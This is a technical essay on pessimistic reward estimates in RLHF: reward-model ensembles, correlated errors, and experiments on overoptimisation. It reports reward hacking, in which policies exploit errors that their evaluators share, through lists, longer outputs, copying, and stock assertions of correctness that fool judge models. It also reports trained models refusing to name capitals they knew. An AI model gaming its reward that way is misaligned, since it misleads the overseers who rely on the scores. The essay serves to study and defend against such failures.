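A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The forum essay *Safety cases for Pessimism* argues that pessimism could support a safety case for an agent that does not lie or tamper with its feedback. In the proposed scheme, the agent acts in the world and records what happens and what reward it gets. An adversary then learns a world-model that gives the agent as little reward as possible while fitting these data almost as well as the best available model. The agent trains inside that world-model.

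Suppose the data contain many lies, all of which people detected and punished. The most likely explanation may be that only detected lies lead to punishment, and an ordinary agent would learn to lie undetectably. But a model in which all lies lead to punishment also fits the data, and the adversary chooses it because it gives lower rewards. According to the essay, the agent can try new and subtle lies in the adversary's world during training and be punished for them, so these lies are no longer outside the training distribution.

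This has the same structure as the linear LCB, with a set of plausible world-models in place of the ellipsoid. If the set contains a model with the intended rewards, the lowest value that any model in the set gives a policy cannot exceed that policy's intended value. The bound holds for every policy, however the agent found it. The first condition is therefore that the set contains such a model, which depends on the quality of the data. Suppose some lies in the data fooled people and earned a high reward. If the intended model gave each such reward a probability of 1%, and the model that penalizes only detected lies gave it 99%, each one lowers the intended model's log-likelihood by log 99 ≈ 4.6 nats relative to the other model. After 1,000 successful lies, the adversary needs at least 4,600 nats of leeway to choose the intended model. That much leeway could also let it choose absurd models,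 such as the essay's example of a God who hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays.

The second condition is that the adversary finds the worst model for the agent's final policy. Suppose there are three actions, and two models fit the data equally well.

| Action | Reward in model 1 | Reward in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 0 |

The pessimistic choice is A, since B and C are each worthless in one of the models. But if the agent currently takes B, the adversary chooses model 1, and an agent that then trains inside model 1 switches to C for a reward of 3. If model 2 is correct, the real reward is 0. The essay allows the agent to train in an inner loop, inside a world-model the adversary has already chosen, so this failure can occur unless the adversary keeps responding to the agent. Even then, an adversary that searches by gradient descent may miss the worst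 model, which would make the agent's estimate too high. According to the essay, the adversary's gradients directly encourage lower rewards, but that doesn't show that the search reaches the minimum.

The essay acknowledges that an agent may be unable to act if the adversary can find a plausible bad outcome for every action, but replies that data can rule such outcomes out. It cites an earlier proof that a pessimistic agent with a mentor does at least as well as the mentor. This fits the general theorem, in which regret is small relative to any policy that the data cover well. But the guarantee extends little further, because an agent meant to do much better than its mentor has to take actions for which the mentor provides no data.

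The essay also predicts that excessive pessimism will cause a graceful failure rather than a catastrophic one. This is plausible for a chatbot that can decline to answer. But when a system already controls something that needs constant attention, doing nothing is also risky, and a pessimistic agent has no reason to prefer it unless the data show that it is safe.

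## What disagreement among reward models cannot reveal

The margin subtracted to make a reward pessimistic usually comes from an ensemble. Developers train several reward models that differ in their random starting weights or in their subset of the preference data, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a common version in which one language model produces an internal representation of the response, and several small networks, called heads, each turn it into a reward. The mean of these rewards is the estimate, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty. A lower confidence bound (LCB) subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean.

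Comparisons don't determine the additive constant in each head's scores, so the scores can have a large standard deviation across heads even when the heads rank all responses identically. Developers can remove these arbitrary differences during training. Heads that agree but are all wrong are much harder to deal with.

### Common and individual errors

Afrin and Shihab write the score that member j of an ensemble gives to a response y as

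r̂_j(y) = r*(y) + b_j + ε_j(y),

where b_j is an offset that applies to every response to the prompt. Offsets don't affect which response wins, so set them to zero. Let ε̄(y) be the average of the J members' errors. The ensemble's mean score is then r*(y) + ε̄(y), and member j differs from that mean by ε_j(y) − ε̄(y). Squaring and averaging over the members gives

average squared error = ε̄² + disagreement,

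where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores. An optimiser that maximises the mean score exploits ε̄, and disagreement measures only the other term.

In the simplest case, each member's error is the sum of a common-mode error c, which is the same for all J members, and an individual error u_j, which is independent across members. The mean error then has variance Var(c) + Var(u)/J, while disagreement averages Var(u) × (J − 1)/J. Adding members shrinks the individual part of the mean error but does not change c, and the disagreement does not depend on c.

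Here are the scores of four members for two responses.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 3, −1, 2, 0 | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.83 | 0.08 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −0.83 | 2.92 |
| True reward | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The reward models disagree widely about A, but their errors cancel and their mean is exactly right. They agree about B, but all overestimate it by about 3. Subtracting the standard deviation from each mean increases B's lead over A from 2 to 3.75, so the pessimistic estimate favors the worse option more strongly than the mean does.

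### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

A larger ensemble would not help, as Afrin and Shihab show in a short proof. Take any function h(y) that averages zero over the candidate responses. Now suppose that the true reward is r* + h instead of r*, and that each member's error is ε_j − h instead of ε_j. Each score is then

(r* + h) + (ε_j − h) = r* + ε_j,

the same as before. The errors still average zero over the candidates, and the differences between members have not changed either. Since the two cases give identical scores for every response, every statistic of the scores is identical too, including the mean, the disagreement and the correlation between members. But the mean error differs by h, so no such statistic can determine it.

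For example, suppose half the candidate answers have a confident tone, and every member of the ensemble scores them 2 points higher than the rest. The confident answers may be 2 points better, or tone may make no difference and every member may overrate the confident answers by 1 point and underrate the others by 1. The scores would be the same in both cases, however many members the ensemble had. New human comparisons could show which is true, but only if the annotators don't favour a confident tone themselves.

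Because h varies between responses, it can change which one is best, unlike the constant that comparisons leave undetermined. It can also be positive or negative, whereas the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood always has the same sign.

Barla and colleagues' lower bound doesn't contradict this, because their policies train on separate comparisons and, in the tabular case, share no features that could cause the same error in all of them.

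Assumptions about how the members' errors arise can sometimes replace outside evidence. *CARE* (2026) separates quality from a confounder, a hidden factor that also affects the scores. In its harder simulation, one group of judges responded mainly to quality, and two others responded strongly to the confounder in opposite directions. When the confounder was strong, a method based on pairwise correlations did little better than chance, while one using three-way statistics still recovered quality. But if all members responded to the confounder in the same way, it would be indistinguishable from quality.

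### Effective ensemble size

Suppose every member's error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the mean error is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

Var(ε̄) = σ²[1 + (J − 1)ρ]/J.

With J_eff independent members, it would be σ²/J_eff. Setting the two equal gives the effective ensemble size,

J_eff = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ).

Four members with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 4/2.5 = 1.6 independent ones. As J grows, J_eff approaches 1/ρ.

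| Members | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

The earlier limit of √(2v log K) on the overstatement of the best of K responses also applies to an ensemble if v describes the error averaged over its members. With ρ = 0.5 and normal errors of variance 1, using four members reduces the limit for K = 1,000 from 3.72 to 2.94, and adding more members cannot reduce it below 2.63.

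Effective size summarises average behaviour and can miss rare joint failures. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time and their errors are pairwise uncorrelated. All three are wrong together 12.5% of the time if their errors are fully independent, never if the number of wrong judges is always even, and 25% of the time if it is always odd. Pairwise correlations therefore don't determine how often all the judges fail together, a classical fact that *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) applies to pools of language models. On a set of mathematics problems, 5.2% defeated every model in the pool, about 2.5 times as many as a standard statistical model with matching correlations predicted. For each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one model was right.

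### How correlated the errors are in practice

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) fine-tuned an ensemble of reward models from the same pretrained language model, giving each a different random final layer and a different sample of human comparisons of summaries. They used the models' disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label next, but this worked no better than choosing at random.

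Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on the full dataset, treated its predictions as the truth, and trained ensembles on a subset with labels drawn from those predictions. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. The labels had no bias relative to the assumed truth, so biased annotators can't explain the weak correlation. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they came from the same pretrained model. They suggest that thousands of members might be enough, but that would only measure the individual errors more precisely. They also suggest pretraining several separate models, which is more promising because it could make the errors less alike.

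Those models had at most 1.3 billion parameters. More recent evidence comes from large language models used as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges like them would not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns.

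When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which the better response is known, and found an effective size of 1.99. Choosing judges from different developers helped little, since the two judges in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different families. Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between this panel and an independent one.

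Some of this correlation may come from errors in the reference answers. If the human majority is wrong about an item, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same error. But random labelling mistakes seem to matter little. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) flipped 10% of the labels for a panel of ten open-weight judges with an effective size of 3.5, and the average correlation rose only from 0.21 to 0.23.

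They also tested three newer and more accurate judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right on 91–93% of RewardBench pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. A mixed panel of eleven strong and weak judges counted as 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was less accurate, at 91.5% compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges.

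Errors that all the reward models share can also make scores too low. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", and rewarded an answer only if a judge was confident enough that it was correct. The judges all had slightly low confidence in correct answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia, so a strict threshold, which is a simple form of pessimism, led them to reject most of these answers. A majority vote of five judges still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve in the training data. On new questions, one trained model refused to name 85% of the capitals of this kind that it had known before training, and the other refused to name 95%.

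### Afrin and Shihab's audits

Judge panels mostly choose between answers, while reward models give continuous scores that a search can exploit. Afrin and Shihab therefore audited five reward models from three families, using two small language models (360 and 500 million parameters) to generate up to 32 responses to each of 200 test prompts. An ensemble of four reward models had an effective size of about 1.5. Another reward model, outside the ensemble, stood in for the true reward. Compared with a single member, the ensemble reduced the overstatement of the best of 32 responses from 1.19 to 0.80 for one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. Regret fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

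The figure of 1.5 depends on the reward model that stood in for the true reward r*. If that model's score is r* + η, each member's measured error is ε_j − η, so the noise η looks like an error that all members share. Suppose four members have independent errors of variance 1, and η has variance 1 and is independent of them. Each measured error then has variance 2 and each pair has covariance 1, which gives a correlation of 0.5 and an effective size of 1.6 instead of 4. The estimated effective size can also be too high, because an error that the stand-in shares with the ensemble cancels in the subtraction. The audit therefore shows strong dependence relative to one reward model, and the true effective size could be higher or lower than 1.5.

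A second audit avoided this problem by using school mathematics problems, where an exact check of the answer gives the true reward. Afrin and Shihab tested every subset of the five members on 32 answers per problem from the smaller generator. Only 44 of the 120 test problems had any correct answer among the 32. The full ensemble's plain mean picked a correct answer for 12 problems. The minimum, the mean minus a multiple of the disagreement, and weights based on the error covariances each did so for 13, CARE for 11, and the best single member for 9. None of the differences from the plain mean was statistically clear.

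Using five ensemble members instead of one raised the share of problems with a correct pick by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and reduced overstatement by 0.107 on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. The two pessimistic rules gave no further reduction. After Afrin and Shihab removed constant offsets, both rules overstated the value of the response they picked by more than the plain mean did. The audit used one weak generator and had few correct answers, so it could have missed a modest benefit from pessimism.

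### What outside evidence would have to provide

Since the scores can't reveal a common-mode error, a developer needs another measure of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. One noisy anchor makes the ensemble's error look larger than it is, but using two can correct this. If the anchors' scores are r* + η₁ and r* + η₂, the ensemble's measured errors are ε̄ − η₁ and ε̄ − η₂. When η₁ and η₂ are independent of each other and of the members' errors, the covariance of these two measured errors is exactly Var(ε̄). In a simulation where that variance was 0.625, a single anchor gave estimates of up to 1.63, while two anchors gave 0.62.

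Afrin and Shihab turn this into a certificate, a limit on the ensemble's error that holds with a stated probability. For each of m prompts, the developer draws two responses and calculates how much the ensemble's measured error differs between them, once with each anchor. Taking differences within a prompt removes the offsets. Half the product of the two differences, averaged over prompts, estimates the variance of the ensemble's error. The developer then adds an allowance for sampling error,

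C₁C₂ √(log(1/δ)/(2m)),

where C₁ and C₂ are the largest possible differences and δ is the permitted probability of failure. Bernstein's inequality, which limits how often a bounded quantity with a known variance can be large, then gives a limit on the overstatement and regret of the best of K responses.

They applied the certificate to the mathematics problems, using the exact check and a reward model as the two anchors. With 80 pairs of responses, C₁ = C₂ = 2 and δ = 0.025, the allowance is 0.61, but the median estimate of the variance was only 0.017. The certificate was valid, but in all 855 combinations of ensemble, rule and number of responses, its limit was no better than the one that follows from the range of the scores. The allowance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to 0.017 would take about 100,000 pairs. A rough estimate needs much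 less evidence, and Hossain and colleagues recommend about 100 trusted labels to find out which judges share mistakes.

Independent anchors are harder to find outside mathematics. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as anchors. The models' rankings of responses had a correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one was a poor measure of quality on those prompts. The certificate is therefore easiest to obtain where an exact check exists, but there a developer could use the check itself as the reward. The certificate also covers only responses from the distribution that supplied the pairs, unless the demanding calibration condition for adaptive search holds.

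### What this means for a lower confidence bound

Suppose a developer has four reward models and assumes that their errors are independent. To get a 95% lower bound, she subtracts 1.645 standard errors from their mean score, estimating the standard error as the standard deviation of the four scores divided by √4. The next table shows what happens when the errors are normal with variance 1 and pairwise correlation ρ. It uses the typical standard deviation of the scores, √(1 − ρ), and assumes that she chose the response in advance.

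| Error correlation ρ | Spread of the scores | Standard deviation of the mean's error | Margin | Chance that the LCB is below the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 77% |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 61% |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 50% |

As the correlation ρ between the reward models' errors rises, their mean becomes less reliable, but the margin subtracted from it shrinks. A developer with trusted labels could compensate by multiplying the spread by a larger number. At ρ = 0.5, subtracting 1.84 times the spread restores 95% coverage. But if training moves the policy to responses for which ρ = 0.9, 95% coverage requires a multiplier of 5.0, and 1.84 gives only 73%.

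Optimisation can push a policy towards responses that every reward model in an ensemble overrates. A policy that maximises the mean reward minus a multiple of the spread avoids responses that only some members overrate. The high-scoring responses that remain are those on which the members agree, either because the responses are good or because all the members overrate them, and the penalty is small in both cases. Optimisers can find such shared errors in practice. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), long training against several evaluators raised their combined reward while true accuracy fell.

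Subtracting a further constant to cover the error that the reward models share might make the LCB valid but, as before, would not change the policy. To steer the policy away from shared errors, the developer must subtract more from the scores of responses that have them. This requires outside evidence about particular kinds of response, including kinds that the policy does not yet produce.

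## Experiments on optimising against a fixed reward model, with and without pessimism

How much a pessimistic reward helps in practice depends on whether the optimiser exploits errors that all the reward models share or errors that only some of them make. Researchers test this by holding the reward fixed, optimising against it increasingly hard, and comparing it with a better measure of quality.

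### How the gold reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements in 2022, using their gold reward model as the true reward. As they optimised harder, the learned reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that two simple formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

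best-of-N: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the reward model. The term a × d has the same form as the true reward in the earlier Gaussian example with independent errors. The term with b is the damage from errors that are not independent. For best-of-N, this damage equals b times the KL, so the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at four times the KL of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak.

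With made-up constants a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain in gold reward from best-of-N peaks at 1.0 when N is about 150. At N = 60,000 the gain falls to 0.66, although the selected responses have a higher learned reward than at N = 150.

Larger reward models and more preference data reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it. A KL penalty raised the learned reward that the policy reached at a given KL, but had no measurable effect on the gold reward at that KL. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues cautioned that this finding might be sensitive to their training settings. A pessimistic reward could in principle do better, because it changes which responses the policy moves towards as well as how far it moves.

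### Pessimism over an ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tested this with a similar simulation in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their gold model 7 billion, and their learned reward models between 7 million and 1.3 billion. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined the scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They ran the experiments once with the gold model's labels and once with 25% of those labels flipped at random, because human annotators disagree at about that rate.

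The minimum of the five members' estimates is a lower bound exactly when at least one member doesn't overestimate the response. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, all five members overestimate a response chosen in advance one time in 32, so the minimum is a valid bound 97% of the time. If the errors are normal with mean zero and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, all five are positive one time in six, so the minimum is valid 83% of the time.

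In the best-of-N experiments, which went up to N = 12,500, neither pessimistic rule led to over-optimisation, and the plain mean led to it only when labels were noisy. All three rules beat the average single reward model in final gold reward, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the pessimistic rules reduced it but did not eliminate it without a KL penalty. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, eliminated it without noticeably worsening the policy. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to achieve the same, and the resulting policy was significantly worse. So neither pessimism nor the KL penalty could replace the other here, and combining them let the policy move further from its starting point than was safe with the penalty alone.

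Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among the five reward models' scores during training. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5 times when the policy maximised the mean score, but only about 20% when the objective penalised variance. This is good evidence that maximising the mean moves a policy towards responses that some reward models overrate and others don't, and that a variance penalty largely prevents this.

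The design favoured ensembles, though. The flipped labels were random, so they contained no systematic preference for a particular style that all five members could learn and the gold model lacked. The members could still share errors because they started from the same pretrained model and saw the same data, but the annotators introduced none. The study also measured only whether the gold reward improved. It plotted gold and learned rewards on separate axes, and a gold reward that no longer falls can still be well below the pessimistic score.

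### Errors that every member shares

Results with human labels were less encouraging. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether ensembles work better when their members come from different pretraining runs. Gleave and Irving had suggested this, but repeated pretraining is expensive. The team pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing factually consistent news summaries.

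The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on test data like the training data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked different responses highest out of 16 more than half the time. The responses a reward model ranked highest also scored considerably worse with reward models from other pretraining runs than with those from its own. Reward models that share a pretraining run evidently share many errors. The difference in scores did not disappear with larger models.

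Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs did best. When Eisenstein and colleagues used the largest reward models to choose among sampled summaries, a single model's choice beat an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time on average, according to an even larger reward model. Choosing by the mean score of five models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and using five from different runs raised it to 90%.

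Pessimism added little. The differences between ways of combining the scores were small, the plain mean was usually at or near the top, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. The pessimistic rules came out slightly ahead only with the smaller reward models on Reddit summaries, where the scores may have been noisier. This fits Coste and colleagues' finding that the advantage of pessimism over the mean appeared when labels were noisy. Averaging already removes much of the individual models' error, and a penalty on disagreement helps most when much of that error remains.

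With reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's scores eventually fell while the training objective rose. This happened most with single reward models, less but still often with ensembles that shared a pretraining run, and least with ensembles from different runs. However, the larger model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. When a prompted language model that had not been trained on those data judged the same policies, its scores showed more over-optimisation. Any gold model that resembles the learned rewards may make pessimism look more successful than it is.

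Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for exploits that survived even in the most diverse ensembles, and found five:

- The assistant wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage of characters that a Reddit summary shared with its source also doubled.
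- News summaries became shorter.
- News summaries contained fewer numbers.

The preference data contain a slight preference for longer Reddit summaries and for copying, which training amplified far beyond anything in the examples. They show no such tendency for lists. In each case every member of the ensemble rewarded the change, so subtracting their disagreement would not have discouraged it. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

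Evaluators from different developers can also fail together. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and rewarded it by the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked if the solution was correct. When the model acted as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as when the true answers were used for the reward, but collapsed after much longer training. By then, the solutions contained many phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

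Adding three frozen evaluators from other model families made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. The average reward across all four evaluators kept rising while accuracy fell. That average was already somewhat pessimistic because it averaged the logarithms of the probabilities. If three evaluators give a solution a 90% probability of being correct and the fourth gives 1%, the ordinary average is 68%, but averaging logarithms gives the equivalent of 29%. One very low probability would therefore have reduced the reward a lot, but the model found wording that most of the evaluators rated highly.

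These evaluators were prompted language models rather than trained reward models, and one of them changed during training because it was the policy. The experiment is still a clear example of an optimiser finding an error that evaluators share, even though nobody directed it to look for one. It also tested outside evidence as a remedy. With a single evaluator, supplying the correct answer in 10% of the evaluation prompts kept accuracy stable, and supplying it in 1% left only a slight decline.

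### Uncertainty from the last layer

Keeping several large reward models in memory is expensive, so later methods estimate uncertainty from one. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use the representation e(y) that the reward model computes just before its final layer. For a given prompt, their margin is

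U(y) = b √[e(y)ᵀ M⁻¹ e(y)],

where M summarises the representations of all responses in the preference data and b sets the confidence level. This closely resembles the linear margin that Zhu and colleagues derived.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learned reward r̂ differs from the true reward r* by at most U(y) plus a constant, assuming among other things an infinitely wide network. They drop the constant because it doesn't affect which response is more uncertain. Dropping it doesn't change the choice of policy either, but it means that r̂ − U need not be below r*, even under the theorem's assumptions.

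Their method, AdvPO, finds the final-layer weights within the plausible range that would be worst for the policy as a whole, instead of subtracting this margin from each response. Suppose the weight on some stylistic feature could be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the feature's value is 1 for half the policy's responses and −1 for the other half. Penalising each response separately lowers the average reward by 1, because each response is scored with the weight that is worst for it. A single weight raises the reward of one half by as much as it lowers the reward of the other, so the worst case for the whole policy doesn't lower the average at all. The result is still a lower bound on the policy's average reward if the true weights are in the plausible range, and it is less conservative. AdvPO also measures the policy's reward relative to a set of acceptable reference responses, which serve the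 same purpose as the reference vector in Zhu and colleagues' method.

In a simulation with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, the gold reward fell under ordinary PPO but not under AdvPO. Zhang and colleagues then trained on real human preferences and compared policies using a combination of GPT-4 and human judgements. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost; the rest were ties.

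| AdvPO against | Dialogue: won | Dialogue: lost | Summaries: won | Summaries: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31.0 | 20.0 | 75.0 | 18.0 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 | 25.0 | 55.0 | 39.0 |
| PPO with U subtracted per response | 36.0 | 24.5 | 67.0 | 30.0 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 | 30.5 | 74.0 | 17.0 |

On summaries, AdvPO's lead over PPO shrinks from 57 points to 16 when PPO also gets the reference responses. Much of the original lead seems to come from comparing with these responses, which were better for summaries than for dialogue. The remaining lead is evidence that pessimism helps. These comparisons measure the quality of the final policy, so they don't show whether its pessimistic reward was below its true reward.

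### A reward model trained to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build pessimism into the reward model itself. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model. It repeatedly draws a set of responses to each prompt, usually 64, and adjusts the reward model to lower the score of the highest-scoring response relative to a reference response. A second term in the objective requires the reward model to keep predicting the human preferences well. Lowering a high score that the data clearly support makes those predictions worse, so the method should mostly lower scores that the data don't support.

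One experiment tested PET on summaries of Reddit posts, using models of one billion parameters. The results below show how often, after PPO, a larger language model judged the policy's summary better than a human-written one.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL | Win rate without KL penalty | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

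Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model produced a nearly useless policy, while the PET reward model produced the best policy in the table. Xu and colleagues conclude that a large KL divergence need not mean over-optimisation, and that adding a KL penalty to PET is too pessimistic. I see no reason in these figures to doubt either conclusion, but the best PET policy scored only 0.6 points higher than the policy trained on the ordinary reward model with its usual KL penalty.

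The advantage was clearer on a second task, completing film reviews with positive sentiment. The same model produced the preference labels and scored the results. The PET policy's completions averaged a 98.3% likelihood of positive sentiment, compared with 91.8% for PPO with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty, and 95.0% for DPO.

PET also improved best-of-N sampling on the Reddit summaries, from 28.4% to 38.2% at N = 16 and from 34.2% to 36.8% at N = 128. However, results with the ordinary reward model were still better at N = 128 than at N = 16, so there was no over-optimisation here for PET to prevent.

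Xu and colleagues describe the intended result as a tight lower bound on a policy's true performance, but they test only how well the policy performs. There are two reasons to doubt that the bound holds. First, PET searches for low scores by gradient descent, and if the search stops short of the minimum, the estimate is too high, as happened with the entropic reward. Second, PET lowers the scores of responses found by best-of-64 sampling, which is only about 3.2 nats from the starting policy, and PPO then went to 114 nats. KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods, but PPO almost certainly reached responses whose scores PET had never lowered. The policy was still good, which is encouraging, but the method's theory does not cover this result because it bounds regret only for best-of-N policies.

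### When the penalty works better without the reward model

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) penalises novelty, using a method called caution. The method reverses a technique that some reinforcement learning agents use to explore, which is to seek out situations where a small network makes bad predictions, because bad predictions are a sign of novelty. Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical responses, then subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the learned reward. Training this network requires prompts and sampled responses, but no human labels.

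They trained it on a 3-billion-parameter model's answers to GSM8K problems. They then used it for best-of-N sampling on new GSM8K problems, the harder mathematics problems in MATH-500, and the difficult non-mathematical reasoning tasks in BigBench-Hard. The true reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Each entry below gives the highest accuracy at any N up to 512, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

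| | Reward model only | Reward model and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline in accuracy and raised the peak. On BigBench-Hard, it raised accuracy at N = 512 from 1.7% to 11.0%, but dropping the reward model raised it further, to 22.1%.

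Accuracy on BigBench-Hard fell from 17.3% to 1.7% as N increased. If the reward model's scores had been pure noise, picking the highest-scoring answer would have been the same as picking at random, and accuracy would have been the same at every N. The highest scores therefore went to wrong answers more often than chance would produce. At the top of the reward model's range, its errors were negatively related to the true reward, as in the earlier Gaussian variant.

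A valid margin would have to outweigh the differences in learned reward there. Caution's penalty was too weak to do this, and Yu and colleagues note that less reliable reward models need a larger penalty weight. But to choose the weight, a developer has to know how reliable the reward model is on the new task, which the uncertainty estimate was supposed to measure.

The penalty favours responses that resemble the model's usual answers to GSM8K problems, and on its own it contains no direct information about correctness. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model's top-ranked response out of 1,000 was a long, wrong solution that didn't follow the required answer format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. For another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted solution from 976th place to first. Yu and colleagues observe that on easier problems most responses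 contain the right answer but some don't follow the format, and that the penalty filters these out. Some of the gain on GSM8K may therefore come from better formatting rather than better mathematics.

Two further tests show how far the prediction error is from a calibrated margin. Predicting the features of a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's features gave at most 74.9% accuracy at N = 512 on GSM8K, compared with 81.0% for caution in the same test. More accurate predictors also made worse penalties. Simpler predictors reached 81.3% to 82.2% at N = 512, while those with about half the prediction error reached 78.4% to 80.2%. Yu and colleagues explain that a very good predictor also reproduces the features of unusual responses, so its error no longer identifies them.

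They do prove that caution beats best-of-N in a simplified linear model. The proof assumes that the learned reward is exactly right along a few familiar directions in the space of responses and wrong only along the others, where the penalty applies. An error along the familiar directions, such as overrating confident answers when the data are full of them, would violate that assumption, and the penalty would not correct it.

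### How often the pessimistic score is a lower bound

Yu and colleagues state that the penalised score should not exceed the true reward, but their experiments can't show whether it does. They rescale both the learned reward and the penalty to have mean 0 and variance 1, while the true reward is 0 or 1. The correct solution that moved to first place had a penalised score of 1.72 and a true reward of 1, but these numbers can't be compared because they are in different units.

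The same difficulty affects simulations with a gold model. When Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels, the better response in any pair had a 75% chance of being labelled as preferred. For a single pair, the learned rewards that best fit this probability under the Bradley–Terry formula differ by log 3 ≈ 1.1, whether the gold scores differ by 0.5 or by 5. The spread of the learned rewards depends on the label noise as well as the gold rewards, so checking a bound requires matching the scales of the two rewards as well as their zero points.

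None of these studies reports how often the pessimistic score was below the gold reward on responses from the optimised policy. Zhang and colleagues came closest, recording the gold reward, the learned reward and the uncertainty of the policy's responses every ten steps of PPO. They found that the uncertainty rose with the gap between the two rewards. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less well on summaries, and adding two more models did not fix this.

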